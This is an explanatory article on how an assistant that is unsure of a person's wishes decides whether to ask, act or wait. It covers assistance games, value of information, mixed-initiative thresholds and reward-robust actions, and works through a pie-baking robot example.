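# When an assistant that is unsure what a person wants should ask, act or wait

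## What is the problem, and what can the assistant do about it?

An assistant, whether a household robot or a program that does office work, often has to start on a request without knowing exactly what the person wants. At any moment it can ask a question, do some of the work, or wait. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics treat this choice as a problem of decision-making under uncertainty, in which the assistant only partly knows the person's preferences. The theory goes back to work in the 2000s on software for office workers and for people with dementia, and researchers now apply it to agents that run on large language models.

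A small example shows most of the problem. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her at the office. It could guess, but might well be wrong. The crust is the same for all three pies, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, uses this example on the podcast TalkRL to explain *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a paper on which he is first author.

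Any cook would come up with this plan, but a common design for machines that learn what people want cannot produce it. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### States, rewards and beliefs

The *state* is everything that matters to the task at a given moment, such as whether the crust is ready, the oven is on, or Alice is home. A *task action*, such as rolling out dough, changes the state of the world, while a question changes what the robot knows and takes some of Alice's time. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. An *episode* is one run of the task, here from the empty counter to the pie on the table.

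A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Alice knows hers, at least in part. The robot has only a list of *candidate rewards*, the reward functions it has not ruled out. Suppose Alice would score the pie she wants at 10, either of the other two at 2, and no pie at 0. The robot then has three candidate rewards, one for each filling she might want.

The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the candidates. Suppose that, based on past pies, it gives 50% to apple, 30% to blueberry and 20% to cherry. It then opens the fridge and finds blueberries that Alice bought this morning. She also eats blueberries for breakfast, so they are evidence that she wants a blueberry pie, but not proof. The robot assumes that she would buy them with probability 0.6 if she wanted a blueberry pie and 0.2 if she wanted another kind. To apply Bayes' rule,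 it multiplies each old probability by the probability that Alice would buy blueberries if she wanted that pie, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| Filling Alice wants | Belief before | Chance of finding blueberries | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Blueberry | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Cherry | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

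An answer to a question goes through the same arithmetic. If Alice always states her wishes correctly, the reply "cherry" has probability 1 when she wants cherry and 0 otherwise, and the belief jumps to certainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the rule in a general form:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · π_user(a_t | s_{t−1}, θ)

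Here θ stands for what the user wants, b for the belief, s for the state and a for whatever the user has just said or done. The last factor, π_user, is the *user model*, meaning the assistant's assumptions about how a person with wish θ would answer or behave. The formula does not check those assumptions. If Alice in fact buys blueberries every morning, the robot has lowered its probability for apple without good reason.

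### One policy or two modules

In an *assistance problem*, a single policy chooses both the questions and the task actions to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. Here the assistant can see the kitchen, and the hidden part of the state is the reward.

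Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version divides the assistant's possible actions into *external actions*, which change the world, and messages, some of which are questions. The total reward is the value of the final outcome, given what the user wants, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong kind of help. A question adds no reward in itself, so it is worth asking only if it improves the steps after it by more than the burden it adds. Once the designer fixes a user model, the user's replies become part of how the world responds to the assistant, which leaves a decision problem for the assistant alone.

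The alternative, *two-phase reward learning*, splits the work between two modules. The first estimates what the person wants by asking questions or watching demonstrations, and the second acts on that estimate. When the first phase consists of questions, this is *up-front elicitation*, in which the assistant asks everything before it acts. The estimate may still be a spread of probabilities, but the assistant can't learn more about what the person wants once it starts acting.

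That restriction determines how the second module behaves. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot which can learn nothing further does best by maximising the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Given what the robot believed before it opened the fridge, an apple pie has an average score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, a blueberry pie 4.4 and a cherry pie 3.6, so the robot bakes an apple pie.

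Suppose the robot starts at four, the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice gets home at six. If a two-phase robot doesn't ask, it has an apple pie ready at six, with an expected score of 6. If it asks first, it waits until six to start and serves the right pie at eight. The robot with a single policy makes the crust by five, asks Alice at six and serves the right pie at seven. It scores 10, minus penalties for the question and the hour's delay.

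The two-phase robot cannot follow this last plan because it must ask all its questions before taking any task action, and the plan requires a task action before a question. The acting module would also have no reason to pause after finishing the crust, since it expects no further information and a crust without a filling scores 0, while an apple pie scores 6 on average. Pausing is worthwhile only if the planner expects an answer at six.

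Shah and his coauthors concluded that having the modules alternate, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, does not solve the problem. They examined the idea because, Shah says, people often suggest it. The modules still plan separately. During its ten steps, the acting module will go straight from the crust to the apples unless the schedule happens to interrupt it in time, and the learning module chooses its questions without accounting for which answers the later work will depend on.

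The distinction concerns what a system does during a task, which is easy to confuse with how engineers trained it. Shah carefully separates the two. Developers who train a model on human feedback in one long phase can end up with an assistant that asks questions in the middle of a job or one that never does.

In principle, a robot with a single policy that lets it ask at any time can do at least as well, by its own estimate, as a two-phase robot, because it can follow any plan the two-phase robot can, including "ask everything first". But computing the best such policy exactly requires working out how the robot's belief would shift after every possible answer and observation, which is infeasible in all but small problems. Two-phase designs remain in use largely because each half is easier to build.

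### From hidden goals to assistance games

Shah credits the single-policy model to earlier work, the first of it from a group at Oregon State University. In a 2007 conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described software that watches a person pursue an unstated goal and picks actions to reduce that person's effort. They modelled this as a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part, and the 2014 journal version calls it a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person picks a goal at the start of the episode and keeps it. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may pass on any turn.

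They tried it in a kitchen game with eight recipes and twelve graduate students in computer science. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but it could not pour, because pouring can't be undone. One version of the assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, and it reduced the number of actions the students took themselves by 54% on average. A version that stepped in earlier reduced it by 64%. Twelve students are too few to conclude much from the difference, but both versions clearly helped while still unsure of the recipe. Neither could ask the students anything, so they learned only by watching.

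Fern's group had modelled the user as part of the environment, someone who behaves in a fixed way regardless of how the assistant interprets that behaviour. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the human is a second player with the same reward as the robot, and so has a reason to teach it.

In their example, a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she does what is best in the moment, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples but cannot tell that the preference is slight, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 at first and gains about 4 later.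 A user model that assumes people act only to complete the task, never to communicate their preferences, would misinterpret her choice.

The same paper shows that, for the best joint behaviour, the robot's choices need to depend only on the current state and its current belief. Someone building such a robot can therefore let it discard the rest of the history, because the belief already includes everything in that history that is relevant to the reward.

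On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell uses the broader name *assistance game* for any problem in which two players share a goal that only the human knows at the start. Shah and his coauthors gave three arguments for preferring this model to two-phase learning. A single policy can make plans that depend on answers it does not yet have, as with the pie. It can ask only the questions that its upcoming work depends on. It can also learn from what people do during the task, so a robot that sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie can fetch the mixing bowl in the same episode.

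Most early experiments took place in small grid worlds, with goals like collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible reward settings, and it uses an environment with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where the assistant sees only what the human does. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for this setting. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best joint policies would have earned, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

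### Ask, act or defer

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) gives an early list of the assistant's options. The assistant can ask the user, help with the most likely goals, or take actions that help with many goals at once. Fern and Tadepalli left asking out of their analysis on the grounds that people and computers lacked a common language. That was a fair reason in 2010, but language models have since removed most of the obstacle. An assistant can now ask almost anything in plain English, so it has to work out when it should.

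*Asking* now gives the assistant information but takes some of the person's attention. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the improvement the assistant can expect in its later decisions. *Acting* covers two different things. Filling the pie with apples relies on one candidate reward being correct. Making the crust is a *reward-robust action*, one that is best, or nearly best, under every candidate, so the assistant can do it without an answer.

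*Deferral* means leaving a question unasked for now while keeping the option of asking it later in the episode. The robot can keep working in the meantime, as it does when it rolls dough before asking about the filling. Deferral is only useful if there will be a real chance to ask later and the work done before then leaves the choice open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a pure case, in which the agent will later learn the true reward whatever it does. Until then, the best behaviour balances expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of possible rewards afterwards. For the robot, this means not putting the apples in the crust before six.

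In Shah's story, the robot has little choice about when to ask, because it can't reach Alice until she comes home. If she had a phone, the robot could call her at four, in the middle of a meeting, and have the right pie ready when she walks in. It could also start on the crust and ask her at the door, which would avoid interrupting the meeting but delay the pie by an hour. Which is better depends on how much she minds the interruption compared with the delay.

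## What is a question worth?

The comparison is between how much Alice minds the phone call and how much better her pie is likely to be if the robot hears from her first. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate the likely improvement.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed the method for statistical sampling, where someone has to decide whether more data would be worth the cost of collecting it. The other usual reference is Ronald Howard's 1966 article *Information Value Theory*. The calculation starts with the expected reward of the best action on the robot's present belief. The robot then goes through the possible answers one at a time, works out what it would believe and do after each, and averages the resulting rewards, giving more weight to likelier answers. The *value of information* is the difference between that average and what it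 could expect without asking:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[R(a) | y] − max_a E[R(a)]

Here q is the question, y runs over the possible answers, a over the possible actions, and R(a) is the reward from action a.

The robot should ask a question when this number is larger than the cost of asking, measured in the same units. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this rule into a loop for agents that run on language models. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each possible question, asks the one with the largest positive remainder, updates its belief and repeats. It acts when no question has a positive remainder.

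Suppose the robot hasn't opened the fridge yet, so it believes Alice wants apple pie with probability 0.5, blueberry with 0.3 and cherry with 0.2. Suppose also that Alice now scores a wrong pie at 4 instead of 2, and the right one still at 10. An apple pie then has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, a blueberry pie 5.8 and a cherry pie 5.2, so a robot that has to guess bakes apple. If Alice always answers correctly, a robot that asks gets 10 every time, so the question is worth 10 − 7 = 3. If the call bothers Alice enough to take 1 point off her score, the robot should make it, but if it takes off 4, the robot should bake apple without calling. The formula doesn't give the size of that reduction, which has to come from evidence about how interruptions affect people.

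Half the time Alice will say "apple", and the call will gain nothing because the robot would have baked that pie anyway. All 3 points come from the other half, when she says "blueberry" or "cherry" and saves the robot from a mistake that would lose 6 points. The value of a perfect answer is therefore the probability that the best guess is wrong multiplied by the number of points a wrong guess loses.

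### When the answer may be wrong

Alice might be distracted, or the line might be bad. Suppose the robot hears the right filling with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. It can no longer be certain after a reply, so it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after each reply.

| Reply the robot hears | Chance of hearing it | Belief in apple, blueberry, cherry | Best pie | Expected score |
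|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | 0.45 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | Apple | 9.33 |
| "Blueberry" | 0.31 | 0.16, 0.77, 0.06 | Blueberry | 8.65 |
| "Cherry" | 0.24 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.67 | Cherry | 8.00 |

The weighted average of the last column is 8.8, so the question is worth 1.8. An error rate of one in five reduces its value by 40%.

The question's value falls faster than the accuracy of the reply. If the reply is right only half the time, with the errors split evenly between the other fillings, the question is worth 0.15, and a robot that hears "cherry" should still bake apple. Below about 45% accuracy, the robot should bake apple whatever it hears, so the question is worth nothing, even though the replies still shift the robot's belief slightly.

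This assumes that the robot knows how unreliable the replies are. If they are right 40% of the time and the robot always acts on them, it can expect 4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4, less than it would get by guessing.

### Can free information do harm?

If the robot does know, a free answer can't lower the reward it expects, because the robot could always ignore the answer and bake the pie it had already planned. Choosing the best pie after each answer can't do worse than that.

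The geometric version is also easiest to see with two fillings, apple and blueberry. Let p be the probability that Alice wants apple. An apple pie has an expected score of 4 + 6p, and a blueberry pie 10 − 6p. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines that cross at p = 0.5. The robot always chooses the pie with the higher expected score, so the graph of its best score is V-shaped, with its lowest point, 7, where the robot is most uncertain.

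Suppose p is 0.6, where the best choice is worth 7.6. If the robot updates by Bayes' rule, its possible beliefs after hearing the answer, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.6. Say the answer moves p to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The best choice is worth 9.4 at 0.9 and 8.2 at 0.3, an average of 8.8, so the answer is worth 1.2. A weaker answer that moves p to 0.65 or 0.55 with equal probability gives 7.9 or 7.3, which averages 7.6. This answer is worth nothing because both new beliefs are on the same straight arm of the V, where apple is still the best pie.

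A curve like this, where the average of any two points is never below the curve at their midpoint, is called *convex*. Taking the highest of any number of straight lines at each point also gives a convex curve, so the argument holds for any number of fillings and actions. Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality. Schwarz makes the same comparison in words in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021): a robot that chooses now gets the maximum of an average, while one that chooses after the answer gets the average of the maxima, which is never smaller.

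The theorem in Schwarz's title comes from I. J. Good in 1967, but the idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson as a forerunner, and Frank Ramsey had already written a version in an unpublished note. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates Good's argument with a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, and each is equally likely to win, so the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a 75% chance of winning in the rain, and the other has a 75% chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the favoured horse and expect to make 25 cents.

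The result depends on several assumptions that could easily fail for a household robot. One is that learning the answer doesn't change the options or their rewards. In Schwarz's counterexample, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that names the villain, she will prefer the biography, and she would have been better off not knowing. Similarly, if the robot is making a surprise pie for Alice's birthday, asking her about the filling would make every pie worth less to her. Any question that delays dinner also breaks the assumption, unless the robot counts the delay as a drawback of asking.

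Asking must also not change the facts that the decision depends on. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes according to whether she expected you to look out of the window, though the weather has nothing to do with the money. If she expected you to look, the black box holds $1, and if not, the white box holds $2. You think both equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you conclude that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your original estimate. An assistant is unlikely to meet such a predictor, but people do react to being questioned, and a person might form a preference only because someone asked about it.

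A wrong user model is a more ordinary danger. After finding blueberries in Alice's fridge, the robot would bake a blueberry pie instead of an apple pie. But if she buys blueberries every morning for breakfast, the blueberry pie has an expected score of 5.8, compared with 7 for the apple pie. Looking in the fridge would then lower the expected score by 1.2 points, even though looking carried no penalty and the robot calculated that switching pies was an improvement.

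Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly, and Neth argues that no reasonable agent should be certain of that. Suppose the robot suspects it has a fault that, more often than not, will make it record the wrong filling with full confidence. It can allow for a bad phone line after hearing the reply, but not for this fault, because by then it will be sure of the wrong pie. It can only protect itself beforehand, and the best way is not to ask. Neth thinks similar doubts can explain why people sometimes reasonably turn down information such as medical tests.

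As Neth notes, Good himself pointed out in 1974 that the argument does not work for someone deciding whether *another* person should learn more before choosing. Anyone who has an assistant is in that position. Alice, who knows about her breakfasts, could reasonably prefer that the robot stay out of the fridge. So even if a robot calculates that an answer is worth having, the person might disagree.

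### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, *information gain*, the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, and learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives one bit. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p_i, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

and the information gain is H before the answer minus the expected H after it. For the three fillings, H is about 1.49 bits, all of which a perfect answer removes.

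Suppose the robot is also unsure what colour Alice would paint her house, and considers four colours equally likely. A perfect answer would give it 2 bits of information. A robot that picks the question with the highest information gain would therefore ask about the house first. But the answer can't affect the pie, so that question is worth 0, while the question about the filling is worth 3.

Bits don't measure how much an answer matters, even if a designer removes the silliest questions by not having the robot keep track of house colours while it bakes. Suppose Alice might want any of eight equally likely patterns on top of the crust, and a wrong one would be 0.1 points worse for her. Asking about the pattern yields 3 bits, twice as many as asking about the filling, but is worth about 0.09 points.

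Information gain has one advantage over a calculation that looks only one question ahead. Suppose the right pie is apple with probability 0.7 and blueberry with probability 0.3, and the robot can text Alice's two brothers, each of whom independently names the right pie 65% of the time. If one brother says "blueberry", apple is still more likely, so a single text is worth nothing. If both say it, blueberry becomes the better bet, and the two texts together are worth about 0.25 points. A robot that values one question at a time would never send the first text, but one that uses information gain might, because the text reduces its uncertainty a little. The full definition of value avoids this problem because the robot can apply it to a whole plan of questions, but the number of plans grows very quickly.

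Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. Both versions of their assistant weighed the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it, but one measured the benefit by value of information and the other by information gain. In runs where the assistant's answer ended the conversation, the two versions gave answers of similar quality. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, the information-gain version and an assistant that asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level used between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the value-of-information version ranked second when questions carried no penalty and first when each carried even a very small one. Both versions looked only one question ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how much better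 either would do if it planned further ahead.

### Doing nothing, asking and acting

The pie robot has to bake something. Office software usually has the option of leaving the person alone, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when it should. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), considers a program that is unsure whether the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. The program can do nothing, ask, or go ahead and help. Each choice can turn out in two ways, depending on whether the user has the goal, which makes six outcomes. Suppose they have these utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

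| The program's choice | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p). The expected utilities of the other two choices have the same form, so each of the three is a straight line when plotted against p. The program picks the choice whose line is highest at the current value of p.

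Leave asking aside for a moment. The lines for acting and doing nothing cross at a probability that Horvitz calls p*:

p* = harm of unwanted help / (harm of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

With these numbers the harm is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the benefit is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* is 0.5. The program should help if the user is more likely than not to want help.

Asking is safer than acting when the user doesn't have the goal, and slightly worse when the user does, because the user has to answer before getting help. The line for asking is highest at middle values of p, so p* is replaced by two thresholds, at the points where that line crosses the other two. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.80, and act when it is above 0.80.

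This is the value of information again, with the burden of being asked already included in the table's utilities. At p = 0.5, a perfect answer would raise the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9. Asking lowers utility by 0.1 if the help is welcome and 0.2 if it isn't, or 0.15 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.15. If questions were annoying enough to lower both entries in the middle row by another 0.2, asking would never be the best choice, and the program would switch directly from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.5.

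Horvitz stresses that these utilities depend on the situation. When someone is concentrating on another task, unwanted help does more harm. If the utility of unwanted help drops from 0.2 to 0, the program should act without asking only once p reaches 0.86. When someone is in a hurry, failing to help is worse. If the utility of failing to help drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the program should start asking when p reaches 0.20. A larger screen makes an unwanted window less of a nuisance, so the program can open one at a lower p.

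Horvitz's group built these ideas into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The group first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from the user's actions. At a low probability, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still call it up by clicking an icon. At a medium probability, an animated character appeared and asked, aloud if the user wished, whether to make an appointment. If nobody replied, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and vanished. At a high probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the appointment for the user to check. Users could set the utilities themselves or set the two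 probability thresholds directly.

If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting from the message, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. It also waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading. In data from several users, people took longer to turn to the calendar after longer messages, until the delay levelled off. The paper describes the design in detail but includes no trial of whether people got more done with it, so it is better evidence that such a system can be built than that its thresholds were good.

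### Why one confidence threshold does not fit every task

A common shortcut drops the utilities and keeps only a threshold. The assistant asks whenever its confidence in its best guess is below, say, 80%, and otherwise acts. The trouble is that the right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. If an answer is always correct and every wrong guess loses the same amount L, a question that costs c is worth asking only when

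confidence < 1 − c/L

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that Alice wants apple, and calling her loses 1 point. On an ordinary evening a wrong pie loses 6 points, so the threshold for baking without calling is 83%. The robot should bake, because her answer would be worth only 0.6 points. If the pie is for a party and Alice scores the wrong one at −50, a mistake loses 60 points and the threshold rises to 98%. Her answer is now worth 6 points, so the robot should call. A robot that bakes whenever it is at least 80% sure would bake both times. The same rule can also lead to unnecessary calls. If Alice barely cares and a wrong pie loses half a point, no answer is worth a 1-point call, but a robot that is 50% sure would call her anyway.

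Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games with different stakes. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to choose the right diagnosis from a list of 15, based on a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, for a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games, but the value-of-information agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

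Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they also varied the penalty for asking a question while keeping the two games the same. For each penalty, they tried different confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions to find the simple rule that performed best.

| Cost per question | Best simple rule | Score of that rule | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
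| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

No single threshold was best throughout, as the formula predicts. The value-of-information agent needed no tuning and did best at the three lowest costs, but not at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked, which shouldn't happen on average if the values are right. The most likely explanation is that the language model overestimated how much the answers would help, so the result is stronger evidence against its estimates than against the rule.

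How much a mistake matters also depends on whether the person can correct it. Suppose the robot texts Alice at four to say that it is going to make an apple pie. She loses nothing if she ignores the message and 1.5 points if she has to correct it. She will need to correct it half the time, so she loses 0.75 points on average, less than the 1 point she would lose every time the robot asked a question. She gets the same pie either way, so the robot should announce its guess rather than ask. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the value-of-information assistant asked fewer questions when the simulated users could correct a wrong answer, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. That total rose with every other method they tried.

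## Which actions are safe to take before the answer is known?

To find steps like the crust, which are right whatever filling Alice wants, the robot can take each candidate reward in turn and work out which actions would be best right now if that candidate were the true one. Write A*(s, θ) for this set of actions, where s is the current state and θ the candidate. A reward-robust action, in the strict sense, belongs to all of these sets:

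a ∈ ⋂_θ A*(s, θ)

An action is "best" here, and so in the set, if no other action could lead to a higher score at the end of the episode.

Few actions pass this test exactly. Cherry pie might be slightly nicer with extra sugar in the dough, for example. Let V_θ(s) be the best score the robot could still reach if it knew that Alice wanted θ, and Q_θ(s, a) the best it could reach after first taking action a. The difference between them is the *regret* of that action under θ. In the weaker version of the definition, the largest regret over all the candidates must be no more than some small number ε:

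max_θ [V_θ(s) − Q_θ(s, a)] ≤ ε

Suppose again that Alice scores the right pie at 10 and a wrong one at 4, and that peeling apples that turn out not to be needed delays dinner enough to lower her score by 0.3 points.

| Step | Regret if apple | Regret if blueberry | Regret if cherry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a plain crust | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peel the apples | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
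| Fill the finished crust with apples | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When ε is 0.1, only making the crust qualifies as safe. Raising ε to 0.5 also allows peeling the apples, which is useless for two of the three pies but wastes little time.

The largest regret doesn't depend on how likely each filling is, so the robot can use it even when its probabilities are inaccurate. Hearing from Alice just before a step, instead of just after it, can't improve the expected score by more than that step's largest regret. For the crust, that limit is 0.1, but the expected improvement is only 0.02 because the robot gives cherry a probability of 0.2.

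### Finding the steps that the plans share

To find the robust steps, the robot can write out the best plan for each filling and compare them from the top.

| Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crust | Make the crust | Make the crust |
| Peel and slice the apples | Rinse the blueberries | Pit the cherries |
| Fill the crust | Fill the crust | Fill the crust |
| Bake | Bake | Bake |

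The plans first differ at the second line, so the robot doesn't need the answer until then. But this comparison can mislead if the robot writes down only one plan per filling. If the apple recipe happened to start with the apples, the plans would differ at the first line, even though the robot could still make the crust first. Starting with the crust is safe if each filling has at least one best plan that starts that way.

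Planning researchers have been able to represent this since the 1970s. In *least-commitment planning*, a program fixes the order of two steps only when one must come first, and it can leave a blank for an object it hasn't chosen. The pie plan would be "make the crust, prepare x, fill the crust with x, bake", with a note that the oven must be hot before the last step. These programs were given their goal, and they postponed choices so that they would have fewer to undo. For a robot that hasn't been told the filling, the same blank shows which steps need Alice's answer. If all three pies bake at the same temperature, the robot can also preheat the oven before she answers.

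Comparing plans by hand works only for a short list of candidate reward functions. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) studies the case where the designer knows only a range for each number in the reward function, which leaves infinitely many candidates. Its algorithm finds the *non-dominated policies*, which are optimal for at least one of the possible reward functions. If all of these policies take the same next step, that step is robust.

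The length of the list depends mostly on how many unknown numbers the reward contains. In random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of about 2 non-dominated policies with two unknown numbers, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. Computing the list for eight took more than 22 hours. But a partial list often does nearly as well. In problems with 256 states and six unknown numbers, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in their regret calculation below 2%. In a follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they add and remove policies while the user answers questions.

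Regan and Boutilier (2009) mainly wanted software that could choose a whole policy from a partly specified reward, so that people would have to answer fewer questions. They weren't mainly looking for a safe first step. They used the *minimax regret* policy, which is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose Alice would score a mixed-fruit pie at 8 whichever filling she wanted. It isn't the best pie under any candidate, but its regret is never more than 2, compared with 6 for a pie with a single filling. This would be a good pie to bake if the robot couldn't reach her. If it can call her for 1 point, it should do that before mixing the fruit, because her answer is still worth 2 points. It can make the crust before calling, because that leaves the choice of filling open.

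### Why the question can wait, and when it can't

If we ignore the extra sugar, the crust is exactly robust. The robot could call Alice either before or after making it. If it calls first, making the crust next is a best move whatever she answers. If it makes the crust first and then calls, it ends up with the same crust and the same answer, and can carry on in the same way. So calling right before making the crust has no advantage over calling right after.

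If the next step is also robust, the robot can swap again, and keep swapping until the question comes right before a step that depends on the answer. When steps are only nearly robust, each swap may lose up to ε, and these losses add up over a long task.

This exchange argument holds only if the answer is just as available and accurate after the step as before it, and asking has not become more burdensome. The first condition can fail when replies are slow. If Alice usually takes half an hour to answer a text, the robot should text her before starting on the crust, so that her reply arrives while it works.

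Making the crust first is more clearly a mistake when Alice is about to board a flight. Suppose she will turn off her phone in ten minutes and wants the pie ready when she gets home. The crust takes an hour, so if the robot makes it before calling her, it will have to guess the filling and will lose the 3 points that her answer was worth. It should call her now and then make the crust.

Making the crust is still robust, but V and Q both describe a robot that already knows what Alice wants, so they leave out how making the crust affects the robot's chances of finding out. Robustness shows that the work won't be wrong, but not that Alice will still be available to answer a question afterwards. To check that too, the robot has to treat her availability as part of the state and compare making the crust with asking, as it would in a full assistance problem.

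### Helping towards several goals at once

Roboticists also use this simplification to choose actions. They pretend that the robot will learn the goal right after its next move, calculate how good each move would then be under each goal, and take the average:

Q_HS(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

Here b(θ) is the robot's current probability for goal θ. This method is called *hindsight optimisation*, or QMDP in the literature on partially observable problems. It is much easier to compute than the exact solution because the robot can solve the problem separately for each goal.

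In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani and colleagues (2017) studied *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a program control the same machine. A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects, and the program adds its own movements. Many earlier systems helped only once they were confident which object the person wanted, but this program helps from the start. If one movement is best for several objects, the program makes it. Otherwise, it favours movements towards the objects the person is more likely to want. It recalculates 50 times a second.

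The program updates its probabilities using only the person's joystick input. If it also counted the arm's movement as evidence, then helping to move the arm towards the cup would raise the probability it assigns to the person wanting the cup.

In their first study, ten participants, all with experience in robotics, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup using both the new method and a predict-first system. They were faster with the new method, and noticed it, and they moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer the predict-first system, though that preference could have been due to chance. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own", and another complained of unexpected movements. People who liked the method let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object, while those who didn't like it were often pushing against it.

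In a second study, 23 people used a fork held by the arm to spear one of three bites of food. They tried four methods: steering without help, the predict-first system, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous arm that picked a bite by itself. Hindsight optimisation was faster and succeeded more often than both unaided steering and the predict-first system. This time people ranked it above the predict-first system, but not significantly above unaided steering, and they again felt less in control as they got more help. The autonomous arm was fastest, but one person pointed out that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

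Javdani and colleagues attribute the change in people's preferences between the two studies to the hard part of the feeding task coming first. People had to turn the fork to point downwards whichever bite they wanted, which meant switching the joystick between several modes. Turning the fork is the equivalent of making the crust. The predict-first system gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because it couldn't yet tell which bite the person wanted. With hindsight optimisation, people finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average. In the grasping study, there was little turning to do before it became obvious which object the person wanted, so early help saved less effort. The explanation fits the comments people made, although the two studies also used different robots and different kinds of participants.

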